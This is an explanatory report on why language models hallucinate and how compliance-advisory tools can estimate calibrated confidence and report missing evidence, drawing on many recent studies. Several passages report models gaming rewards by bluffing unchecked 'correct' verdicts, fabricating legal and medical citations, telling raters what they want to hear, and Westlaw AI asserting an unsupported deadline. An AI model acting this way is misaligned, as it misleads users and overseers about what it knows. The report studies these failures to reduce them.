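Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to judge whether a computer program was correct. The models received b points for answering "correct", a verdict that was never checked, and r points for answering "buggy", but only if they also supplied an input on which the program failed. If a model's attempts to find such an input succeed with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy program scores pr points on average, while falsely calling the program correct always scores b. Models should therefore stay honest when pr is greater than b.

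One of the code models had a success rate of 0.735 before this training. If a working input earns 1 point, the honest verdict earns 0.735 points on average, less than an unchecked "correct" worth 0.8 points. Bottman and Oblomkov ran experiments on both sides of the break-even point, where the two verdicts earn the same on average, in seven settings, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. They define collapse as a run ending with the model giving the honest verdict on 20% or fewer of the relevant items. No run collapsed when the honest verdict earned more on average. Some runs slightly below break-even also avoided collapse, because the model got better at its honest attempts before the unchecked verdict became dominant.

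Too large a reward for honesty also caused errors. When pr was three times b, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Rewards for abstaining involve a similar trade-off. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only right answers made an 8-billion-parameter model more accurate but also made it never abstain. Adding a fixed reward for abstaining made the model abstain too much. Abstentions scored highest in any group of sampled answers with no right ones, so the model learned to abstain before it had explored enough right answers. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for abstaining can cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

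These experiments give good evidence that rewards can create or remove guessing. However, the models tested are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the results don't show which rewards commercial developers use. A buyer therefore can't infer from these experiments that a given vendor's model guesses because of its training.

### A test on legal and medical citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, examined released models doing work closer to that of an advisory tool. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to track. A fake citation could be an example, because it looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it.

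In the study, Naboulsi asked 12 open models 900 questions on US federal case law, medicine and other research, without retrieval. The models came from three families, each with a pretrained version and versions from three stages of post-training. He registered his predictions before running any model.

Asking post-trained models for citations raised the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources led to about 45%, so length alone does not explain the rise. In the pretrained versions, asking for citations lowered the rate from 9% to under 1%, but this is weak evidence of caution because those versions seldom cited anything. When Naboulsi added a fourth model family, its pretrained version also fabricated more when asked for sources.

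He then tested whether incentives, rather than ignorance, explain fabrication. If models fabricate because training rewards it, post-training should raise fabrication most on questions whose real sources are obscure, where the incentive to invent one is strongest. The rate on those questions rose from 5% before post-training to 57% at its final stage, but it rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources. With the fourth family included, the rise was slightly steeper on questions with well-known sources, contrary to his prediction.

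The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on rewards. Most of the increase appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations, and before the stages that use preferences or rewards. Models may have learned from the examples that a good answer to such a request contains citations. Naboulsi accepts that instruction-following alone could explain his results and concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven.

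His study is a single-author preprint, and he checked its automated citation judge against one person's labels. He included no closed commercial models. Still, the prompt had a large effect in law, medicine and research. Users of a tool without retrieval should not assume that asking for sources makes an answer safer, since the request may produce more false citations to check.

### Errors that better scoring would not remove

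The incentive account applies to a model that lacks an answer and guesses. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study models that have the relevant facts but fail to use them. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. Across 2,925 questions, eight configurations of leading models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts separately.

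Their explanation is that a familiar association outweighs the detail that should decide the case. In compliance work, a model might have learned both a reporting duty and its exemption, yet apply the duty because it appears far more often in training text. Rewarding abstention would do little to prevent this kind of error, since the model may have no signal that its answer is doubtful.

The experiment is stronger evidence that such errors occur than it is for the theory behind them. The theory assumes that, once a model is choosing between two candidates, the rest of the question does not change which one it prefers. The best configuration was right more than 97% of the time, so the deciding fact evidently did change the preference in most cases. The models also had to pick an answer, so the results don't show how often they would have expressed doubt if they could.

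*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two further explanations. One is a mathematical result that no language model can match every computable truth on every possible question. This rules out a model that answers everything correctly, but a system can still avoid false answers by declining to answer, as the database example shows. The other is that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward agreement over accuracy. An advisory tool with this fault might confirm a user's mistaken reading of a rule even when it could have given the right one.

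### Signals inside the model

A model that guesses may still contain internal information that separates familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. Researchers look for this information in features, which are patterns of network activity that respond to a particular concept.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports features in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish films, cities, songs and athletes the model can recall facts about from those it cannot. Artificially strengthening the "unknown" features made the model decline questions about subjects it knew, while strengthening the "known" features made it invent details about unfamiliar subjects. These features therefore help control whether the model answers.

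Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined to answer by default, but features for familiar names suppressed that default. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, although the model could not recall a paper of his. The name of a well-known statute might do the same when a user asks about one of its obscure sections, but this is an inference from a few traced examples in an older model.

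Internal signals can also reveal fabrication after the model has answered. Naboulsi trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activity, to separate true from false general statements. It worked well on those, but on citations from an 8-billion-parameter model its AUROC was 0.43, no better than chance. A probe trained on citations reached 0.89 on citations from questions not used in its training. He warns against concluding that the model "knows" which citations are fake, since the probe shows only that the activity differs. Bottman and Oblomkov studied a model that training had caused to bluff on logic puzzles. They found that a probe fitted before that training could still read the right verdict from the model's activity.

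The output of a model can therefore be less informative than its internal activity. A developer could build a detector that uses this activity to flag doubtful answers, but would have to train and test it on the kind of error the tool makes. A firm that buys access to a closed model usually can't see its internal activity and must estimate confidence in other ways.

### What developers say they want

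Developers' written standards favour admitting uncertainty. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI prefers that they express uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than give confident information that may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues summarise the December 2025 version as ranking a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence.

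Most of the benchmarks in the survey contradict these standards by giving a wrong answer the same score as no answer. The standards rank a wrong answer below no answer, but they don't specify how much worse it is. On SimpleQA, o4-mini gave 4.6 more right answers than GPT-5-mini per 100 questions, and 56 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does less than about a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good, o4-mini is still the better choice, and preferring it is consistent with the ranking. The harm is likely to be many times greater than that when a wrong answer leads to a missed filing deadline, so a buyer needs to know how the vendor weighed errors against abstentions when it chose its model.

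## How to obtain a confidence level that matches accuracy

An advisory tool can estimate how likely an answer is to be right in several ways, and the choice of method depends first on how much access the developer has to the model. DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the developer sees only the text that goes in and comes out. Grey-box access adds figures such as the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word), and white-box access lets the developer inspect the whole network. Many commercial models offer only black-box access.

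| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | Text only | A few words of output | Too high on hard questions |
| Read token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none | Too high once the model has reasoned its way to an answer |
| Ask whether the answer is true | Text only, or token probabilities | One short request | The model misses its own mistake twice |
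| Compare several answers | Text only | Often 5 to 15 more answers, plus comparisons | Misses errors that the model makes every time |
| Use a second model | Text only, or the second model's internal activity | At least one request to another model | Errors that both models share |

### Asking the model for a number

The simplest method is to tell the model to end its answer with a probability from 0 to 100%. The most useful recent test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), put 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 commercial models. The questions covered arithmetic, spatial puzzles, exact words from well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

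The test used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of the newest Google models in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee a good score. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, and none of the question types resembled compliance work, so a buyer can't assume these rankings apply to a compliance tool.

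A model's stated probabilities can be informative even on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimate its chance on each. On the 87 that remained after an audit, the estimates separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.714.

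Models usually err toward overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) suggests that this happens because the number is itself generated text, and the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. All three researchers are affiliated with a company that builds an alternative kind of model, and the ConfidenceBench results show that the best models' numbers are quite informative. Still, the explanation fits the finding in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) that stated confidence is sensitive to the wording of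 the prompt.

One remedy is to have the model rate alternative answers too. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a reporting deadline is 30 days. Asked separately about 60 days, it gives 70%, and about 90 days, 40%. Only one of these deadlines can be right, but the figures add up to 200%. Wang and Zhang describe a method called DiNCo that divides the first figure by the total, giving 45%. It also adjusts for alternatives that overlap, then averages the result with a measure of how consistently the model gives the same answer.

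### Reading token probabilities

A model calculates a probability for every token it writes, and some providers return these probabilities with the answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) averages the logarithms of these probabilities and converts the average back into a probability. This takes almost no extra computation.

Averaging token probabilities can overstate a model's confidence in its answer. For example, a model might write "within 30 days" with probabilities of 95% for "within", 60% for "30" and 99% for "days". The geometric mean is 83%, although the number that matters, "30", got only 60%. Using the probability of "30" alone would be better, but the tool must then identify which token contains the answer, which is easy for a "yes" or "no" and hard for a paragraph. The score can also be too low, because the model may split its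 probability between "30 days" and "thirty days", which are the same deadline.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning usually settles the final answer, so the model gives that answer a probability close to 100% whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a small reasoning model that answered 63% of its test questions correctly. The model's token probabilities had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.36, but their AUROC of 0.72 was the highest of the seven methods compared on those questions. The probabilities were therefore far too high, but still useful for ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct.

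Even the order of confidence scores can be unreliable. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. A higher token probability meant that the answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. A developer who turns on a reasoning mode therefore has to test the scores again.

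### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In this method, the tool sends the model a second request with the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is true. With grey-box access, the tool reads the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Otherwise, it can convert the reply into a number, for instance 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect".

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the grey-box version on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. The method's AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 on errors that varied between attempts, but only 0.53 to 0.75 on errors that the model repeated. A model that has learned the wrong deadline will probably also rate that deadline as correct. BSDetector, another method in Wang and Zhang's review, gives the model's rating of its own answer a weight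 of 30% and agreement between repeated answers a weight of 70%.

### Comparing several answers

When a model's confidence in an answer is low, the answer often changes if the question is repeated. The tool therefore runs the same question through the model several times, with some randomness in the output, and measures how much the answers agree.

The comparison has to be of meaning, because "30 days" and "thirty days" are the same answer. The usual technique is semantic entropy. A separate language model checks each pair of answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The tool then calculates

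H = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If six of ten answers give 30 days, three give 60 and one gives 90, H is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. As *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) explains, grouping by meaning stops harmless paraphrases from looking like doubt. A compliance tool needs to check the grouping as well, since "30 days" and "one month" can mean different deadlines in law.

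Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy was the best training-free method for detecting errors that varied between attempts, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. Wang and Zhang tested 24 black-box methods on four models and four sets of questions. No single method was best throughout, but those that combined several signals did well under most conditions. A developer can start by combining the model's stated confidence with agreement between five answers, but should then compare the alternatives on the tool's own questions.

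### Errors the model makes every time

Suppose a regulator shortened a deadline from 60 days to 30, but most of the model's training text predates the change. The model may answer "60 days" in all ten samples. Agreement is then 100% and semantic entropy is 0, just as they would be if the answer were right. More samples can't reveal the error, and retrieval doesn't help if it returns the same outdated passage every time.

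Tan and colleagues separated these repeated errors from the rest, counting an error as repeated when 15 further answers all meant the same as the first. The table gives the range of AUROC values across four models and two question sets.

| Method | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
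| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, with a second model added | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The poor result for semantic entropy partly follows from how repeated errors are defined. They always show perfect agreement, while right answers sometimes vary, which makes many right answers look more doubtful than the errors. But the other methods also did worse on repeated errors, even though they don't measure agreement.

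Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. Repeated errors may therefore make up a larger share of all errors as models grow. Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model, the chance of a match on one set of mathematics problems rose from 30% to 49%. These results are a reason to trust agreement less, but not to turn reasoning off, because the model also made far fewer errors with it on.

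Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on graduate-level science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is rough because it comes from students' separate runs and nobody logged the exact model version. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, the majority answer's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. A tool that chooses from a list should therefore change the order between attempts.

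### Using a second model

Different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. The simplest way to use this is to ask a second model the same question and lower the confidence when the two disagree.

Tan and colleagues also trained a probe on the second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer. Combining this probe with one on the first model produced the last row of the table. In a separate test, the second model's probe alone reached 0.87 on repeated errors, against 0.83 for the first model's probe. This could help a developer whose main model is closed, since an open model can read the closed model's answers. However, all the models in the experiment were open, and the probe needs answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

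The second model needs to be accurate on the subject without making the same mistakes as the first. DNV warns that its estimates can mislead on material unlike its training data. If both models learned from the same outdated web pages, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Wang and Zhang similarly argue that when several models debate an answer but share a bias, the debate takes more computation without improving the estimate.

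### Whether models act on their own confidence

A developer might prefer to let the model decide when to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use confidence to make this decision. They gave GPT-4o and three open models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They used the recalibrated token probability of the chosen option as one measure of confidence. For a second, verbal measure, they asked the model in a separate request to rate its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

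The researchers then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its abstentions, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty. To test whether confidence causes abstention, they altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B by adding or subtracting a pattern that distinguishes high-confidence from low-confidence answers. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. This is good evidence that confidence helps to cause abstention.

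Verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the recalibrated probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. The paper also reports 0.90 for GPT-4o's probabilities, apparently on the questions used for calibration, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Verbal confidence still predicted abstention in all four models after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. They infer that a model uses a richer internal signal than either measure captures. That signal guides the model's behaviour, but it may not be a better indicator of whether its answers are correct.

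A model that acts on its confidence can still make poor decisions. When GPT-4o was allowed to abstain, it gave 23 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 34 fewer right ones. It also followed explicit thresholds poorly. At 80% confidence, it should have answered whenever the instructed threshold was below 80%, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was about 46%. DeepSeek reached that point at about 76%, much closer to the correct 80%. A developer who wants a particular threshold should have ordinary software compare it with a calculated confidence score.

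### Recalibration

All these methods produce raw scores, which need recalibration before the tool shows them to users. The developer collects questions that users have really asked, and an expert marks the tool's answers right or wrong without seeing the scores. The developer then compares each range of scores with the share of right answers in it. Suppose 500 marked answers give this result:

| Raw score | Answers | Right | Confidence to report |
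|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 70–89% | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| Below 70% | 80 | 32 | 40% |

The tool now reports 80% whenever the raw score is 95%. These figures are estimates, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points in the first row and about 11 in the last, because the last has far fewer answers. The developer should also check the map on marked answers not used to fit it.

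With token probabilities, the usual technique is temperature scaling, which replaces the table with a single number, τ. A model assigns each option i a score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by τ first:

p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ exp(z_j/τ)

A τ above 1 makes the model less confident. Kumaran and colleagues fitted τ on 1,000 questions separate from the test questions and obtained 4.1 for GPT-4o. At that value, a raw probability of 97%, with 1% on each of the other three options, becomes about 50%. Scaling reduced the calibration error on the test questions from 0.257 to 0.037.

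In the same study, recalibrating GPT-4o's verbal confidence with a method that fits a rising curve reduced its calibration error from 0.266 to 0.001. Its AUROC was still 0.546, barely better than chance, because recalibration changed the confidence values but not how they ranked the answers. Recalibration therefore can't make a score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer should choose the method that separates them best on the tool's own questions, and then recalibrate it.

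The map becomes invalid when the model changes. DeepSeek needed a τ of 29.3, so GPT-4o's 4.1 would have left it heavily overconfident. The developer should also repeat the work when users begin to ask a different type of question, and when the law changes, because answers the expert marked right may now be wrong. The same check applies to commercial decision models that return a probability with each result.

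### Why a map fitted in one field can fail in another

When questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than confidence. Michael and colleagues found that the models tended to be overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. Nearly all of them were underconfident on easy science questions. In another test, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated an average probability of 34.2%, but only 9.6% of the guesses were that close. When the margin was wide, they tended to be underconfident.

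The same raw score can therefore need raising for one kind of question and lowering for another. Suppose a developer fits a map on routine questions about filing deadlines, where answers with a raw score of 85% are right 95% of the time, so the map raises 85% to 95%. The firm then uses the tool for questions about exemptions, where answers with that raw score are right only 60% of the time. For these questions, the raw score was 25 percentage points too high, and the map makes it 35 points too high.

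Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a first model's answers were right. The second model's calibration error rose from 0.07 on the type of question used in training to an average of 0.24 on six other question sets.

Fitting a separate map for each question type avoids the problem if there are enough marked answers for each type. Before extending a tool to a new field, a developer could have an expert mark 100 answers in that field and check whether the old map is still accurate. Without this check, the tool should not present its percentage as tested. Better models may reduce the problem without removing it. On the age-at-death test, the reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others, and their overconfidence rose much less with difficulty.

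### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

A developer who can train the model can also reward accurate confidence directly. In the method of Damani and colleagues, the model reasons, answers and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then receives

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64.

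Overstating confidence lowers the average reward under this formula. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while stating 95% earns only 0.24. In general, if the chance is p, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and it is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other scoring formulas don't always favor that answer. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0.

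Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions, each with several paragraphs of evidence, after removing some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
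| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions. The error on other questions was still large, at 0.21, so a model trained this way also needs recalibration in each new field. The experiment used one small model, and a firm that buys access to a closed model usually can't repeat it.

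In the middle row, ordinary reasoning training reduced calibration error on similar questions because the model became more accurate. On the other sets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error grew. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.50 in both cases, so stated confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

Other later stages of training can also do harm. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human ratings distorted a model's internal probabilities. This fits Kalai and colleagues' point that post-training can break calibration. Even training a model to express doubt can have side effects. When Damani and colleagues first trained a model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty, its calibration on mathematics was the best of any version, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

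### Confidence in a long answer

The methods so far give one score to one answer, but a compliance memo may make ten separate claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For the whole memo to have a 95% chance of being right, each claim would need a chance of about 99.5%.

Errors in a memo are rarely independent. Suppose a memo makes ten claims, each 95% likely to be right. If all ten depend on the same reading of one clause, they may be right or wrong together, and the chance that all are right could be as high as 95%. If no two errors ever occur in the same memo, that chance falls to 50%. A tool therefore can't calculate its confidence in a memo by multiplying its confidence in each claim unless it knows how the claims are related. It can instead have an expert check whole memos and count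 how many contain no errors.

A single figure for the memo also doesn't show the reader what to check. Suppose the tool reports 60% for a memo whose weak point is the claim that a small-firm exemption does not apply. A reviewer would have to read everything to find that claim. If the tool instead reports 98% for the deadline and 65% for the exemption, the reviewer can start with the exemption.

A tool produces such figures by splitting the answer into claims and scoring each one. For example, it can answer the same question several times and check how many of the other versions support a given sentence. DNV notes that this takes considerable extra computing, since additional models have to extract and score the claims, and that there is no consensus on how finely to divide an answer. "The firm must report within 30 days" could be one claim or two, a duty and a deadline. For advisory work,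 it makes sense to divide wherever one part could be wrong while the other is right. It also makes sense to recalibrate the scores using individual claims that an expert has marked, because a calibration map fitted on whole answers may not hold for single claims.

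## How to find and report missing evidence

A confidence level doesn't show whether the tool ever saw the document that would settle the question. If a tool reports 65% confidence that a small-firm exemption does not apply, it may have read the exemption and found it unclear, or it may never have found the exemption. The reviewer needs to know whether to interpret the exemption or look for it. An evidence inventory shows this by listing the facts and authorities that an answer needs and what the tool found for each.

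### Building an evidence inventory

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A tool could find Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which sets a 30-day limit, and answer yes. That rule is real and on the right subject, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who trusted the tool might give up on day 35 with 25 days left.

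A tool can guard against this error in four steps:

1. Before searching, list every fact and authority that could change the answer. Here these are the type of opponent, the general deadline, any exceptions and the date of the judgment.
2. Search for each item separately.
3. Compare each claim in the draft answer with what the search found, and mark it as supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted.
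4. Record which sources the tool searched, up to what date, and which relevant sources it could not search.

For the appeal question, step 3 might give this result:

| Claim | What the tool found | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civil appeals are due in 30 days | Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets this limit, with an exception for cases involving federal agencies | Partly supported |
| This person has 30 days | Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days | Contradicted |
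| This person has 60 days | Rule 4(a)(1)(B), and the user named a federal agency | Supported |
| This person can still appeal | No judgment date in the question | Unsupported |

The list has to come before the search, because a list built from search results will omit any exception the search missed. For recurring questions, an expert can write the list once. In the Colorado pay-cut case, the list would include whether the claimant objected, so the tool could report when a file lacked that fact. For an unusual question, a model has to draft the list and may leave out an exception. The list therefore makes a missed exception less likely but can't rule one out.

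Only some sentences need an entry. Taranukhin and Shwartz would limit checks to "consequential" claims, those that could change what the user does, such as a deadline or an eligibility rule.

Two examples in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, by Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), show that the marks require close reading. A section of Utah law bars a state agency from recovering its legal costs when it overpays someone through its own administrative error. A tool might cite that section as proof that Utah forgives such overpayments, but the section also requires the person to repay the money regardless of fault. Vermont's code still contains a wage test that applied only to benefit years beginning between January 1988 and March 1993. A search of today's code will find it, so the tool has to check the dates in the text as well as the date of its collection.

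### Why "not found" does not mean "does not exist"

A search can return nothing because the item doesn't exist, because the collection lacks it, or because the search missed it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how often AI systems confuse these causes. They gave models excerpts from legal briefs and asked them to find the false citations, using web searches and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. The test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup did not return. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as fabricated. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, confirmed 40 others through further searches and left 33 undecided.

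The checking system let GPT-5 mark a citation as correct, hallucinated, or pending if it was undecided. Without a mark such as "pending", a tool has to give a verdict even when its search is inconclusive.

An empty search is stronger evidence that something doesn't exist when the collection searched is more complete. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations are fabricated, and a database holds 90% of the genuine ones. A search will fail to find the 50 fabricated citations and 95 genuine ones, so only about a third of the citations not found are fabricated. If the database held 99% of the genuine citations, the search would fail to find only about 10 of them, and about five in six of the citations not found would be fabricated.

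Liu and colleagues describe a similar difference between Canada and the United States. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, whose coverage is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. One Canadian tribunal remarked that checking whether a cited case exists takes only a simple search there. The United States has no free equivalent, so failing to find a case in a free American database is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

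The tool may also have stopped before it finished. GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts. In the error analysis, it had not finished checking 36.7% of the false citations it missed. An inventory should therefore distinguish "searched, no match" from "not searched".

A tool can fairly report that something does not exist if it has searched a complete and current official register, or if a source rules it out. Otherwise it should report the search itself, for example "no match in CourtListener on 10 October; Westlaw not searched".

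### Omissions in a test of fifty states

Lawyers often need to know which states have a certain kind of law, and both Westlaw and LexisNexis sell AI tools advertised as producing a fifty-state survey in minutes. In March 2026, Afane and colleagues at Stanford published a test of these tools on unemployment insurance law. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while starting a business. The answer key came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling. The researchers also tested STARA, a research tool that reads statutes together with their definitions and cross-references.

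| | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing laws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes to everything | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correction | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The last column is recall. Lexis+ AI had a recall of 0.29, so it left out 71 of every 100 laws in the answer key. Its accuracy was still 64%, because many states don't have the law in question and leaving them out was correct.

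A user would not have seen these omissions. One question was whether a state can deduct food-stamp overpayments from unemployment benefits. Lexis+ AI replied with a short list of states, described as those "identified in the search results", that left out both Alabama, which has a statute allowing this, and Alaska, which does not. A user could not tell from the list that only Alabama's omission was wrong. The published rates imply that when Lexis+ AI left a state out, the state had the law nearly 40% of the time.

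The omissions also depended on how the researchers ran the search. They put 24 of the questions to Lexis+ AI again, asking about three states at a time instead of all fifty. Twelve answers changed, eight of them from no to yes, and accuracy on these questions rose from 66% to 83%. The law was the same in both runs, so states were often missing because of how the search was run. A tool that reported "Alabama: searched, no match" would tell the user what to check, and it would be more useful if it added that the search finds only 29% of such laws.

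Westlaw AI made the opposite error and answered yes too often. Asked whether employers in Virginia can make voluntary payments into the state's unemployment fund to lower their tax rate, it answered yes. It acknowledged that "the provided statutes do not explicitly mention this 120-day deadline", and relied on "general practice" instead. It quoted no statute that allowed such payments, and the researchers judged the answer wrong. Asked the same question about Tennessee, it gave a 120-day deadline and cited a section that mentions neither that deadline nor voluntary payments.

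In the Virginia case, the tool reported an evidence gap, but the gap did not affect its answer. A reader who looked only at the "yes" would have missed the gap. If the tool had to mark each claim as supported or unsupported before answering, the claim that Virginia allows these payments would be marked unsupported, and ordinary software could then block an unqualified "yes".

### How far to trust the comparison

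The result for STARA needs some caution because some of the researchers had helped to build it, and they fully rechecked only its errors. Doing the same for the commercial tools would have taken too long. STARA had reported 181 laws that were not in the government's tables. The researchers read the statutes and found that 135 of these laws existed, which raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%.

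A full review would probably not have closed the gap. Lexis+ AI reported 97 laws that were not in the tables. Even if all of them existed, its accuracy would rise only to about 70%. Westlaw AI reported 596, but the researchers checked 47 of these, from three sample questions, and found only 5 valid. At that rate, its accuracy would rise to about 62%. Westlaw AI was also at a disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background they gave the other two tools. Both products may have improved since they were tested.

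Lists compiled by people can also be incomplete. Government lawyers had missed these 135 laws, including nine in Michigan. The researchers think the lawyers missed some of them because states use different terms for the same idea or put the relevant words in a definition or cross-reference. A tool that treated the government's tables as complete would have wrongly reported that these laws did not exist.

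STARA also missed 69 laws, partly because a keyword filter removed provisions with unusual wording before the model could read them. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rules on looking for part-time work are in regulations or policy documents, but STARA searched only statutes. An accurate report for Nevada would be that the tool found no statute and did not search the regulations. The researchers did not systematically recheck laws that both STARA and the government had marked as absent, so STARA may have missed more than 69.

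### Testing whether the retrieved passages are enough

Retrieval software usually ranks passages by how similar they are to the question, but a similar passage may not contain the answer. For example, a question about an interest rate on one date closely matches the official notice for another date. A sufficiency test therefore checks whether the passages contain all the information needed for a definite answer before the model responds.

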